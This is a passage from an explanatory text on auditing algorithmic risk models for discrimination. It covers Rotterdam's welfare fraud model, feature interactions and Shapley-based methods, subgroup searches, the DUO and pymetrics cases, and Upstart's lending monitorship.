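Lighthouse Reports ran two tests on each input. The simple test compared groups as they appeared in the records, such as the scores of men and women. The controlled test was counterfactual and covered the whole population. To test sex, for example, the journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone's sex to male in one and female in the other, and ran the model on both. Some inputs cannot change independently (a parent must have at least one child), so the journalists identified more than 130 rules linking inputs and changed the linked inputs together. They counted a score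 as high risk if it was above the cutoff for the top 10% of the original records, a threshold they took from the city's code.

| Comparison | Simple test | Controlled test |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women's average score 0.01 higher | Almost 0.02 higher; women 1.25 times as likely to be high risk |
| Parents and non-parents | Parents slightly over twice as likely to be high risk | With one child, 10.9% of the copy is high risk, against 10% of the original records |
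| Dutch requirement not passed and passed | Almost twice as likely | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Weak and strong Dutch on all language inputs | | About 2.2 times as likely |

The controlled test showed a larger gap for women than the simple test did. Other characteristics that were more common among women must have lowered their scores and hidden about half of the effect of sex. Lighthouse Reports suggests that better Dutch might be one of these characteristics. When the journalists repeated the tests on artificial records that imitated the real ones, the simple test showed that the model flagged men slightly more often, but changing the entry for sex to "female" still raised the scores. An auditor who compared only the flag rates would have concluded that the model was biased against men.

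For parents, by contrast, most of the disadvantage disappeared in the controlled test, so it came mainly from characteristics that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

Language had the largest effect of the three. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination by origin to select people as high risk because of their language, and Rotterdam later concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It is harder to establish whether they were proxies in the strict sense. Many violations arise because recipients must report small changes in their circumstances through a procedure they do not understand, so weak Dutch might predict mistakes even among people of the same origin. The journalists could not check this, or compare false positive rates between groups, because the city refused to tell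 them which people in the records had broken a rule.

*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses published documents to examine how much explanation methods could have helped the city. It identifies five types of hazard in the system around the model and considers what explanation methods could at best have achieved for each. It concludes that these methods could reasonably deal with only a small fraction of the hazards, and that several major ones would have remained even if the city had used an interpretable model. For example, an attribution can show that weak Dutch raised someone's score, but not whether the city's past choice of whom to investigate had skewed the training data. The paper also cites a 2021 report by Rotterdam's Court of Audit, which found that nobody had clear responsibility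 for the system as a whole, a problem that explaining individual scores would not have corrected.

Rotterdam knew about some of the disparities. Its code contained a script that checked for over-representation by sex, age, district and relationship status, but it checked each attribute separately, so it could not have revealed a problem specific to, say, young mothers. The city said it had never run that script but had run similar checks, which found bias. It changed the selection of inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021.

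### Changing several features together

Lighthouse Reports could not test every combination of 315 inputs, so it built a few profiles based on characteristics that had raised scores in the single tests and on interviews with people who had been investigated. "Sara" is a single mother of two who is short of money. "Yusef" is an Arabic-speaking migrant who has not passed his Dutch exam and shares a flat in a neighbourhood with many migrants. The journalists gave these characteristics to everyone in the data, one combination at a time, and ran the model on each altered copy of the data.

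Mothers with financial difficulties were almost three times as likely to be rated high risk as men with the opposite characteristics. The journalists then combined the two profiles into a migrant mother. When everyone in a copy of the data had this combined profile, more than 26% were rated high risk, over five times the rate in a copy where everyone was a single Dutch man. The journalists had chosen characteristics they already knew raised scores, so these ratios describe the extremes of the model's behaviour. The gap between ordinary groups of recipients is smaller.

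The WIRED story also takes a typical recipient, a 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, and changes his characteristics to match Sara's. He starts at place 16,815 in a ranking of 30,000, where anyone above about 27,000 risks an investigation. After four changes, he is at place 28,717.

| Change | Places gained | Approximate rise in score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Male to female | 4,542 | 0.41 |
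| Two children | 2,134 | 0.22 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 0.45 |
| Trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 0.48 |

The number of places is a misleading measure of importance. Lighthouse Reports did not have the real ranking, so they simulated one by drawing 30,000 scores from a normal distribution with the mean and spread the city had given them. The last column uses this simulated ranking to convert places back into scores. Trouble paying bills gained the fewest places but raised the score the most, because scores are crowded in the middle of the ranking and sparse near the top. The journalists also made the changes in a single order, whereas a Shapley value would average over all 24 possible orders.

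### Interactions

Sara's high score might simply be the total of several separate penalties, or some of the characteristics might reinforce one another. The second possibility is an interaction. Let f(a, b) be the model's score, with a = 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and b = 1 for a parent and 0 for someone without children. The interaction between sex and parenthood is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

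This is the effect of being a woman among parents minus the effect of being a woman among people without children. If it is zero, the combined effect of the two features is the sum of their separate effects.

Lighthouse Reports' figures are detailed enough to calculate the interaction for Rotterdam. Being female raised the average score by 0.018 among parents and by 0.022 among people without children, so the interaction is −0.004. Mothers had the highest average score of the four groups because the penalties for being female and for being a parent added up. The interaction was close to zero and slightly lowered mothers' average score.

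Accumulated penalties can still produce an interaction in the decisions. Suppose a model gives childless men a score of 0.40, adds 0.06 for women and 0.06 for parents, and flags anyone who scores at least 0.50. Fathers and childless women both score 0.46 and are not flagged, while mothers score 0.52 and are. The interaction is 0 in the scores but 1 in the flags, because only people with both characteristics cross the threshold. In this way, modest effects on scores can make a large difference to who is investigated.

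The average of −0.004 may also hide larger interactions in individual cases. In a decision tree, a question about sex can send men and women to different follow-up questions. As the Pulitzer Center text points out, being male might then raise the score for some people and lower it for others, and these effects would cancel out in the average.

#### A worked example

An extreme case makes the cancellation easier to see. Suppose a population is half women and half men, half of each sex are parents, and a model gives these risk scores:

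| | Parents | No children | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Men | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The interaction is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.8. Being a woman adds 0.4 to a parent's score and subtracts 0.4 from the score of someone without children. If the office investigates everyone who scores above 0.5, it investigates all the mothers and none of the fathers. Overall, it still investigates half of the women and half of the men, so the model satisfies demographic parity between the sexes.

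The Shapley value of sex for a mother is the average of two changes in the expected score. Revealing her sex first leaves the expected score at 0.5, because women as a whole average 0.5. Revealing it after parenthood raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.7. The average of the two changes is 0.1. For a childless woman, the Shapley value is −0.1. The values average zero across women, even though each woman's value is either 0.1 or −0.1. Sex and parenthood are independent here, so the interventional and observational versions of the Shapley value agree.

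Several of the methods used on the census classifier would find nothing wrong with this model. Lundberg's comparison of average Shapley values would show no difference, because all the averages are zero. The Equal Treatment Inspector would also fail, because half of each sex has a Shapley value of 0.1 for parenthood and the other half has −0.1, so the second classifier has no basis for guessing anyone's sex. Even Lighthouse Reports' controlled test on sex would miss the problem if the auditor looked only at totals, because the all-male and all-female copies would have the same average and the same number of flags.

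Averaging the absolute Shapley values for sex would show that the model uses it, since the result is 0.1 instead of 0. A counterfactual test that records the change for each person would also show this, because switching sex would shift everyone's score by 0.4 and reverse every decision. Neither result shows who is worse off. To find out, the auditor has to compare mothers with fathers and childless women with childless men. Such comparisons are easy with two features but soon become impractical with more.

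### Measuring interactions among many features

In a model with hundreds of inputs, the interaction between sex and parenthood may itself depend on age, language and everything else. Shapley-Owen effects extend the Shapley calculation from single features to pairs and larger sets. Ruess (2024), in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, applies them to fairness. The value of a set of features T is the amount of variation in the scores that someone could predict from those features alone:

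val(T) = Var( E[ f(X) | X_T ] )

For a pair of features i and j, the method takes each set T of the other features and computes

val(T ∪ {i, j}) − val(T ∪ {i}) − val(T ∪ {j}) + val(T)

The Shapley-Owen effect averages these results, first over all sets of the same size and then over the sizes. Each result has the same form as the interaction defined above. A positive effect means the two features predict more together than separately.

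The worked example has no other features, so T is empty. Neither sex nor parenthood predicts anything on its own, but together they determine every score. Every score is 0.2 away from the average, so the variance is 0.04. The effect of the pair is 0.04 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.04, which means the interaction accounts for all the variation in the scores.

Because the effect is a variance, it doesn't show which group gets the higher score. It would still be 0.04 if the model gave 0.3 to mothers and 0.7 to fathers. An auditor can recover the direction by replacing val(T) in the formula with v(T), one person's expected score. A mother then gets 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.2 and a childless woman gets −0.2.

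Ruess gives an example that resembles a decision tree with separate branches for men and women. Three inputs are independent coin flips. If the first is 1, the output equals the second, and if the first is 0, the output equals the third. The first input alone does not predict the output, but its pair effects with the second and the third are both 1/16. The pair effect of the second and third inputs is zero, from which Ruess wrongly concludes that the decision is "completely unbiased" with respect to that pair. Those two inputs together predict half of the variation in the output, and the zero means only that their effects add together without interacting. By Ruess's reasoning, a model that penalised people for their sex and again for their ethnicity would count as unbiased if it simply added the two penalties.

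Negative effects are also ambiguous, because they can appear when the model contains no interaction. If two inputs are copies of each other and the model uses only one, each input alone predicts as much as the two together, and the formula gives a large negative value. Welfare records contain many inputs that overlap in this way, such as the 20 measures of language.

The calculation also takes a very large amount of computing. Rotterdam's 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs, and for each pair there are 2³¹³ sets of other features, a number with 95 digits. Ruess reduces the work by approximating the model once with a sum of polynomials and calculating every effect from their coefficients. To keep the sum short, the method usually relies on the assumption that only interactions among a few features at a time matter. That may be reasonable in engineering, but whether it holds for Rotterdam's model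 is close to what an auditor would be trying to find out, since each of the model's trees could combine up to nine features. An explainable boosting machine avoids part of this difficulty because it keeps its pairwise terms separate.

#### Information in the decisions

Another approach, in *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022), measures disparity in bits. It starts from the mutual information between the protected attribute and the decision, which is how much the decision reveals about the attribute. This is zero under demographic parity and 1 bit if the decision completely reveals an attribute that divides the population in half.

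To find out where the information comes from, they use a technique called partial information decomposition. It divides what two variables A and B jointly reveal about the attribute into four parts:

- information that only A contains;
- information that only B contains;
- redundant information, which both contain;
- synergistic information, which appears only when someone knows A and B together.

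Dutta and colleagues propose two ways to divide a disparity among features. One requires access to the model and holds some features constant to see how the disparity changes. The other needs only a log of past cases and decisions, and measures a feature's contribution as the information about the protected attribute that it shares with the decision. The second method also works when an official makes the final choice. If the decisions contain information about the protected attribute that none of the recorded features accounts for, the disparity must have another source, such as the official's own judgement.

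One of their examples has the same structure as the case of mothers and fathers above. A college admits the high scorers of one group and the low scorers of the other, so both groups have equal admission rates. The method with access to the model assigns +0.5 bits to group membership and −0.5 bits to the test score. These sum to zero, the true disparity, but the separate values show that one feature is masking the effect of the other. The method that uses only the log assigns zero to both features, so it misses the discrimination.

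The log does contain the evidence, though. In the welfare example, knowing only whether a person was flagged doesn't help predict their sex, and neither does knowing only whether they are a parent. Together, the two facts determine the person's sex, so the decomposition would show 1 bit of synergistic information. The log-based method doesn't detect this because it counts only redundant information. An auditor could find the same pattern without information theory by comparing the flag rates of mothers and fathers.

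Any such comparison needs enough people in every combination. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 combinations, so Rotterdam's 12,707 records would average 12 people in each. Dutta and colleagues demonstrated their method on 10,000 artificial admissions records with three features. They acknowledge that the number of feature sets becomes a problem for larger models and that the method needs further work for continuous features such as income.

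### Searching for the worst-affected group

Courts have also had difficulty with combinations of attributes. Ruess cites the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of a case in which Black women sued an employer for discrimination and lost because it had hired women, all of them white. Checking sex and race separately could not reveal how the employer had treated Black women. An auditor usually can't list every such group in advance, but an algorithm can search for the groups with the largest disparities.

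Gitiaux and Rangwala (2019) ran such a search on COMPAS, the criminal-risk tool, in *Multi-Differential Fairness Auditor for Black Box Classifiers*. They used records of about 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, and counted scores of 8 to 10 as high risk. Their method has three steps.

1. Reweight the records so that African American defendants and other defendants have similar ages, charges and criminal histories. Otherwise the search would pick up differences between the defendants themselves.
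2. Train a classifier to predict, from those characteristics, where being African American and being rated high risk go together. If the ratings were unrelated to race among similar defendants, it could not do better than chance.
3. Repeat the training with weights that gradually exclude the less affected people, until the remaining group reaches a minimum size chosen by the auditor.

The search ended with defendants who had little criminal history. In this group, COMPAS rated 6% of African Americans as high risk, against 2% of the others, although both had less than one prior felony on average. Among all defendants, the figures were 14% and 5%, which is a similar ratio but a larger gap in percentage points. The comparison within the group is fairer because it is between people with similar records. Among all defendants, African Americans had an average of 4.4 prior felonies, against 2.5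 for the others, which might explain some of the overall gap but can't explain much of the gap within the group.

Gitiaux and Rangwala overstate this result when they present it as evidence of disparate treatment, because they matched defendants on five characteristics and COMPAS may have used other information that differed between the groups. The percentages are also small, and the 6% figure had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across random splits of the data. The same search found no comparable disparity between men and women.

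They also searched models that had already been repaired for fairness. On the Adult census data, an ordinary classifier was 1.88 times as likely to predict a low income for women in the worst-affected group as for similar men. Two standard repairs brought the overall ratio between the sexes close to 1, but in the worst-affected groups it was still 1.44 after one repair and 1.6 after the other. The women in the worst-affected group after the second repair were about 49 years old on average, worked 49 hours a week and had 13 years of education, which was above average.

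### Searching without protected data

The COMPAS search needed each defendant's race. Many European organisations do not hold such data, partly because privacy law restricts its collection. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that does not need this data. It examines how the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, chose which students to check for grant fraud between 2012 and 2023. Students who lived away from their parents could get a grant, and some claimed it while living at home. DUO used a simple points system with three inputs, which gave more points to vocational students, younger students and students who lived close to their parents.

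The method sorts students into clusters. It begins with everyone in one cluster, then repeatedly splits the cluster in which the risk ratings vary most into two groups of students with similar characteristics, until further splits would make the clusters too small. Because a search for differences will always find some by chance, Holstege and colleagues set aside 20% of the records to test whether the clusters really differed. The method produced three clusters for 214,599 students from 2014.

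| Typical students | Number | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, usually living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students, often living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

Holstege and colleagues estimated the last column, the share of students with a non-European background in each cluster, using figures from the national statistics office. The office had supplied that share for each combination of education, age and distance. Without these figures, the audit would have shown only that DUO rated vocational students living near their parents as high risk, which anyone could have learned by reading the points system. Clustering is more useful when the rules are unknown or too complicated to read. Even then, it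 can only suggest which groups to examine, and auditors still need data on the backgrounds of the people in them. For DUO, group totals from the statistics office were enough, so the agency never had to record any student's background.

The statistics also showed that young students in general were less likely to have a non-European background, but those aged 15 to 18 who lived within a kilometre of their parents were much more likely to have one. No single input would have suggested this pattern. DUO's system gave extra points for both the age and the distance. The two characteristics interact in the population rather than in the scoring rule, much as a combination of details on a loan application can reveal race. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

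### Hiring tools that pass an overall audit

A group can also be disadvantaged only in certain jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games, designed by the company pymetrics, that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trained a classifier to tell current employees in the role from random people in its database, and used it to recommend applicants. Employers usually rejected applicants who weren't recommended.

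Across all positions combined, the classifiers recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues then repeated the calculation for each position, since US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact if it failed the four-fifths rule and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the false alarms that arise from testing hundreds of positions.

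By this standard, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants would have been 17.6%. The affected positions were popular and received 26% of all applications from Black candidates. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian candidates for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have gone forward.

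Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the pattern to the trade journalist Jackie Dunham for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026). Bana described a hypothetical model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. The gaps would cancel out as in the example of mothers and fathers, with the job in place of parenthood. In the data, however, dilution seems to have been more important. Only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on white applicants, so large gaps in the opposite direction were rare. Averaging mostly hid the large gaps against Black applicants in some positions because the gap was small in many others.

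These disparities arose even though the games recorded nothing about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. The study does not establish whether the disparities were unlawful. To defend them, an employer would need to show that the games predict performance at work, which Bommasani and colleagues did not test. The true number of affected positions is probably higher, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the analysis left out positions where too few did.

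Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position. New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its guidance describes a vendor pooling data from several employers for a single audit and does not address differences between positions.

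## Upstart's lending model: testing for proxies of race

The journalists in Rotterdam lacked the data they needed to check whether the language inputs were proxies in the strict sense. The law firm Relman Colfax had much better access when it examined the credit model of Upstart, a US online lender. Its lawyers and statistical consultants had data on applicants, the repayment history of past loans and a way to retrain the model. They found no input that appeared to act as a proxy for race, but they did find that the model approved Black applicants at a markedly lower rate than white applicants. They and Upstart never agreed on what to do about the gap.

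### The monitorship

Upstart's platform approves and prices consumer loans on behalf of banks. A machine-learning model predicts the chance that a borrower will default or repay early, and a pricing engine turns the predictions into an interest rate. If that rate exceeds every eligible bank's maximum, the platform rejects the applicant. Most of the inputs come from ordinary credit records, but some concern education, such as the typical income of graduates from the applicant's school.

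In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that similar applicants paid more for Upstart loans if they had attended a historically Black college or a Hispanic-serving institution. Upstart disputed this, but in December it joined the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, in appointing Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. By then Upstart had stopped grouping schools by their students' entrance-test scores. It had also adjusted the income figures for schools where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. If graduates of such a school earn 10% more than the average for these schools, the model now treats them as earning 10% more than the average for all schools. The monitor tested only the revised model, so it is not known whether the earlier version would have passed.

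The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) generally forbids lenders from using race as a variable in a credit model. A lender could easily evade the ban by substituting a variable that stands in for race, so lawyers commonly treat using a close proxy as disparate treatment too. Relman Colfax looked for variables that strongly predict race and whose contribution to the model's accuracy comes entirely or in significant part from that correlation.

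### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Upstart did not know its applicants' race, so the monitor used estimates that the company already produced for its own tests. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts from the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname and updates it using the applicant's address:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

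Suppose 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying each share by the relative likelihood gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2/1.8, or 67%. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race.

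In its disparity figures, the monitor counted this applicant with a weight of 0.67 among Black applicants and 0.33 among white applicants. It left out American Indian and multiracial applicants because BISG is unreliable for them. It inferred sex from first names and took age from dates of birth, dividing applicants at 62 because federal rules use that age to define "elderly."

### The proxy test

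The test began with surrogate models that took the same inputs as Upstart's model but tried to predict the borrower's race instead of the borrower's risk. The surrogates in earlier cases had instead imitated the model being audited. One of the new surrogates was a ridge logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and keeps the weights small. Another was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The monitor compared both with a null model that ignores the inputs and guesses at random in proportion to each group's share of borrowers.

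The measure of success was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of people assigned to a group who belong to it, and recall is the share of the group's members whom the model assigns to it. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect model scores 1. Relman Colfax later repeated the test for sex and age.

| Attribute predicted | Null model | Ridge regression | Random forest | Part of the distance from null to 1 covered by the better surrogate |
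|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 | 11% |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 | 28% |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 | 53% |

The monitor judged the gains for race and sex too small to matter and the gain for age substantial, but gave no numerical threshold. The last column, calculated here from the scores, suggests that the case for dismissing the gain was weaker for sex than for race.

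The auditor next screened individual variables using Information Value, which compares how two groups are distributed across a variable's possible values. For each value, or band of values, the auditor subtracts the second group's share from the first's and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the first share divided by the second. The Information Value is the sum of these results. If 64% of one group and 36% of the other answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the Information Value is 0.32. If the shares are 57% and 43%, it is 0.08.

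The monitor set the threshold at 0.3. Every variable scored below 0.1 for race and below 0.3 for sex, but some exceeded the threshold for age.

Many of Upstart's inputs overlap heavily, and a surrogate might attribute to one input the predictive power shared by several near-copies. The monitor therefore also converted the inputs into principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of the inputs. It kept enough components to account for more than 95% of the variation in the data and dropped the rest, about 54%. It then fitted a new surrogate and removed the components that best predicted race until the surrogate did no better than the null model. This required removing another 15% of the components, or about 200, so the information about race was spread over many components. The check could still miss information about race in components that account for very little of the variation,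 because the monitor had already discarded them.

The last step would have tested why a variable was useful. The monitor planned to train Upstart's model on white applicants only, with and without the suspect variables, and then to do the same with non-white applicants. If the variables improved predictions in neither group, their usefulness in the full model probably came from distinguishing the groups. Prince's example of the men's clothing store uses the same reasoning. But the monitor intended to run this step only on variables that failed the Information Value screen, and no variable failed it for race. The monitor therefore never tested whether any input was useful because it was a proxy for race.

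#### Age

The monitor did run the last step for age. It trained the model on borrowers under 62 and on borrowers aged 62 or over, with and without the flagged variables. Removing them did not have large effects on the model's performance, but at least one effect was statistically significant, and Relman Colfax concluded that the variables were not solely proxies for age.

That conclusion leaves open whether their usefulness comes largely from age, which would be enough to make them proxies. A variable could get nine-tenths of its usefulness from age and still have a small effect within each age group. The groups were also very broad. Among borrowers under 62, graduation year still distinguishes a 25-year-old from a 55-year-old, so it could help the model within that group by measuring age.

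Two kinds of flagged variable came from outside ordinary credit records: graduation year and another that the monitor kept confidential. Upstart found that the confidential variables' average and median SHAP contributions were nearly identical for older and younger applicants. A pure proxy for age would probably have shown a difference, but averages and medians can hide effects that cancel out, as they did in the example of mothers and fathers.

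Age is also a special case under ECOA, which permits a lender to consider it in an older applicant's favour. Applicants aged 62 or over had a favourable adverse impact ratio (AIR) at Upstart in early 2021. Upstart already capped some time-based variables to make them less informative about age. For example, a lender might record any account open for more than ten years as ten years old. The monitor recommended a lower cap for non-traditional variables such as graduation year, and Upstart agreed.

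### Proxies formed inside the model

Relman Colfax cautioned that a machine-learning model can combine inputs into new internal variables, and that one of those might act as a proxy even if none of the inputs does. It said its surrogates could neither show nor rule this out.

The two coin flips in Mougan and colleagues' example also show why screening variables one at a time is not enough. Two of a lender's inputs, A and B, could behave like those coin flips and together determine an applicant's race.

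| A | B | Race |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | White |
| 1 | 1 | White |
| 0 | 1 | Black |
| 1 | 0 | Black |

Half of the white applicants have A = 1, and so do half of the Black applicants, so the Information Value of A is zero. The same is true of B. A regression that adds up weighted inputs can't predict race either, because the best weight for each is zero. Principal components don't help, since they are also weighted sums. But a decision tree that splits on A and then on B identifies every applicant's race. If Black borrowers in the training data defaulted more often for reasons the other inputs didn't capture, a lending model could use the same two splits to lower Black applicants' scores.

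Retraining by group could expose this proxy. Among white applicants, A and B are always equal, so the combination never varies and can't improve predictions. If the pair helped the model only by revealing race, removing both inputs would not reduce accuracy within either group. The monitor's procedure would never have reached that test, because neither input would have failed the screen.

A good enough surrogate that uses all the inputs jointly would answer much of the caveat. Every internal variable is a function of the inputs, Z = h(X), so it cannot contain information about race that the inputs lack. In terms of mutual information, where R stands for race,

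I(R; Z) ≤ I(R; X)

If no method could predict race from the inputs at all, no combination of them inside the model could be a proxy for race. The monitor's random forest used all the inputs together and could represent combinations like A and B, so its result is better evidence about internal variables than the caveat suggests.

The evidence is still limited by how well the forest finds combinations of inputs. A tree is usually built one split at a time, with each split chosen for how much it immediately improves the prediction. Neither A nor B improves it alone, so a tree built from Upstart's inputs, which yielded more than a thousand components, might never use both. The forest scored below the simpler regression for all three attributes, perhaps because there were no strong combinations to find or because it was poor at finding them. An auditor could check by adding two artificial inputs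 that jointly encode race and seeing whether the surrogate detects the combination. A surrogate at least as flexible as the lending model and trained in a similar way would also help, because it would probably find any pattern the lending model could.

The inequality is also less reassuring when the inputs do contain some information about race. A surrogate would score about 0.495 if the inputs revealed race with certainty for 11% of borrowers and it guessed at random for the rest. Nothing suggests that Upstart's data looked like this, but a single average score cannot rule it out. Errors in the race estimates add uncertainty, since even a surrogate that predicted true race perfectly would disagree with some BISG labels.

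A high score would have shown that the model could use its inputs as a proxy for race, but not that it did. The surrogates for age raised the same problem, and the monitor had to retrain the lending model to learn more. Relman Colfax suggested that Upstart weigh the benefits of its complex model against those of a more interpretable one. In an explainable boosting machine, for instance, an auditor could list every pair of inputs that the model combines and test each pair for its relationship to race.

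### The approval gap

The monitor tested separately for disparate impact. For this test, it assigned all applicants the same loan amount and term, and excluded those no partner bank would have considered. Using data from the first quarter of 2021, it found that the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants was below its threshold of 0.90. The ratio for women was also unfavourable but stayed above 0.90. Differences in interest rates did not cross the monitor's threshold for any group. The ratio for Black applicants was again below 0.90 in data from the third quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022.

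The monitor, Relman Colfax, did not adjust these figures for creditworthiness. It argues that doing so would assume that using credit scores is justified, which is part of what the test should determine. Another measure might predict repayment equally well and exclude fewer Black applicants.

The gap led the monitor to look for a less discriminatory alternative, and an automated search over combinations of inputs and training settings produced several. The monitor favoured one that significantly improved the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, though its error was 4.8 points higher than that of Upstart's model on the company's confidential error score. Another alternative would have raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90, but its error was 15.3 points higher and the monitor would not have recommended it.

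### When is another model good enough?

Before 2026, the official commentary on ECOA included a test of whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by a less harmful practice. Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how to apply this test to a model with slightly lower measured accuracy.

Relman Colfax, the monitor, started from the fact that any accuracy figure is uncertain. Upstart divides its loan data into parts, trains the model on all but one and measures its error on the part left out, repeating this until it has tested every part. The results of five such tests varied, and the monitor calculated that the average error had a standard error of 10 points. It reasoned that Upstart, by adopting the model, had accepted that performance might fall anywhere in that range, so an alternative whose average error was within 10 points of the current model's would serve the business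 reasonably well.

Upstart tests both models on the same parts of the data and checks whether the difference between them is statistically significant. This removes the variation that affects both models equally. Suppose the existing model's errors on five parts are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's are 484, 496, 505, 514 and 526. The averages are 500 and 505, and the standard error of the existing model's average is about 7, so the alternative passes the monitor's test. But the alternative did worse on every part, and Upstart's test would easily detect that.

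Upstart's comparison is the statistically better way to find out which model is more accurate, but the monitor was asking whether the difference is large enough to matter. The monitor's answer was only partly satisfactory because it relied on a standard error, which shrinks as the number of tests grows. The monitor acknowledged that with 15 tests the allowance would have been about 5 points instead of 10. A lender that measured its model more carefully would therefore have less room to adopt a fairer one, even though its business hadn't changed.

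The monitor got better evidence by testing models on later loans. It trained a baseline model and a less discriminatory model on borrowers from before December 2018, then tested both on loans from early 2019. The less discriminatory model's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's on loans from the original period, but only 0.4 points higher on the later loans, where it did better than the baseline in two of five subsets. The monitor had used later data to decide which inputs to remove, so the test was not fully independent.

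The estimated business effects could support either side. If the existing model's predictions were exactly right, the favoured alternative would increase the number of accepted loans by 3.7% and bring Upstart more fees, but it would reduce the expected profit of the banks and investors who fund the loans by about 3.6%. Upstart argued that it depends on their capital and that its business is to offer the most accurate predictions possible. The monitor replied that the existing model was not exactly right, since it appeared to overestimate defaults.

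Relman Colfax, the monitor, was most concerned that lenders would rarely adopt an alternative model if it had to perform as well as the existing one. Developers optimise the existing model on the same measure used in the comparison, so alternatives will usually score slightly worse. Under such a strict rule, a lender's testing would risk becoming "window-dressing". Upstart maintained that its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

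The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point. Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the favoured alternative never went into use. The company adopted most of the other recommendations, including the proxy test and the 0.90 threshold for starting a search.

### An audit that compared profits

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) object that a low AIR may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness. They instead compared an unnamed US online lender's profits across groups, using 79,251 personal loans it made in 2019. A lender that prices risk accurately in a competitive market should earn about the same return from every group. If it earns more from one group, it has probably charged that group too much for the risk.

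| Borrowers | Annual return on loans |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8%, depending on the group |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

By this measure, the lender's prices favoured Black borrowers and men. Coots and colleagues found that the lender's policy of aiming for higher returns on riskier loans would have produced the opposite pattern, because Black borrowers and men were among the groups with the highest target returns. The gaps also remained when they simulated every approved applicant accepting the first offer, so differences in shopping around are an unlikely explanation.

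The researchers traced the gaps at least partly to miscalibration. A model is calibrated for a group if, for example, 10% of the members to whom it assigns a 10% risk default. The lender withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the lender's inputs, without race or sex. Their model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The lender's interest rates are indirect evidence that its own model made similar errors. Among borrowers paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

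This error is almost the reverse of a proxy problem. If the inputs had identified Black borrowers reliably, the model could have learned their higher default rate from the training data and predicted it correctly. The error suggests that the inputs were not complete proxies for race, at least in the ways that mattered for default.

Adding estimates of race and sex to the model corrected the calibration but barely improved the ranking of borrowers by risk (the AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667). Approval rates would have fallen by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and risen by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would have risen by 0.8 points for Black borrowers. The lender could not lawfully make this change, because using race or sex in the model would be disparate treatment.

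The two audits would thus push a lender in opposite directions. An auditor who relies on the AIR looks for ways to approve more Black applicants, while one who compares returns might conclude that the lender already undercharges those it approves. The findings are compatible, because one concerns access to loans and the other their price relative to risk. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that their test would miss a lender that rejected minority applicants at random and charged the rest a fair price. They also estimated race with BISG, and cite research showing that such estimates may significantly understate racial disparities.

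### US law in late 2026

Since the monitorship ended, federal agencies have withdrawn support for the half of its work that dealt with disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, the rule that implements ECOA, with effect from 21 July.

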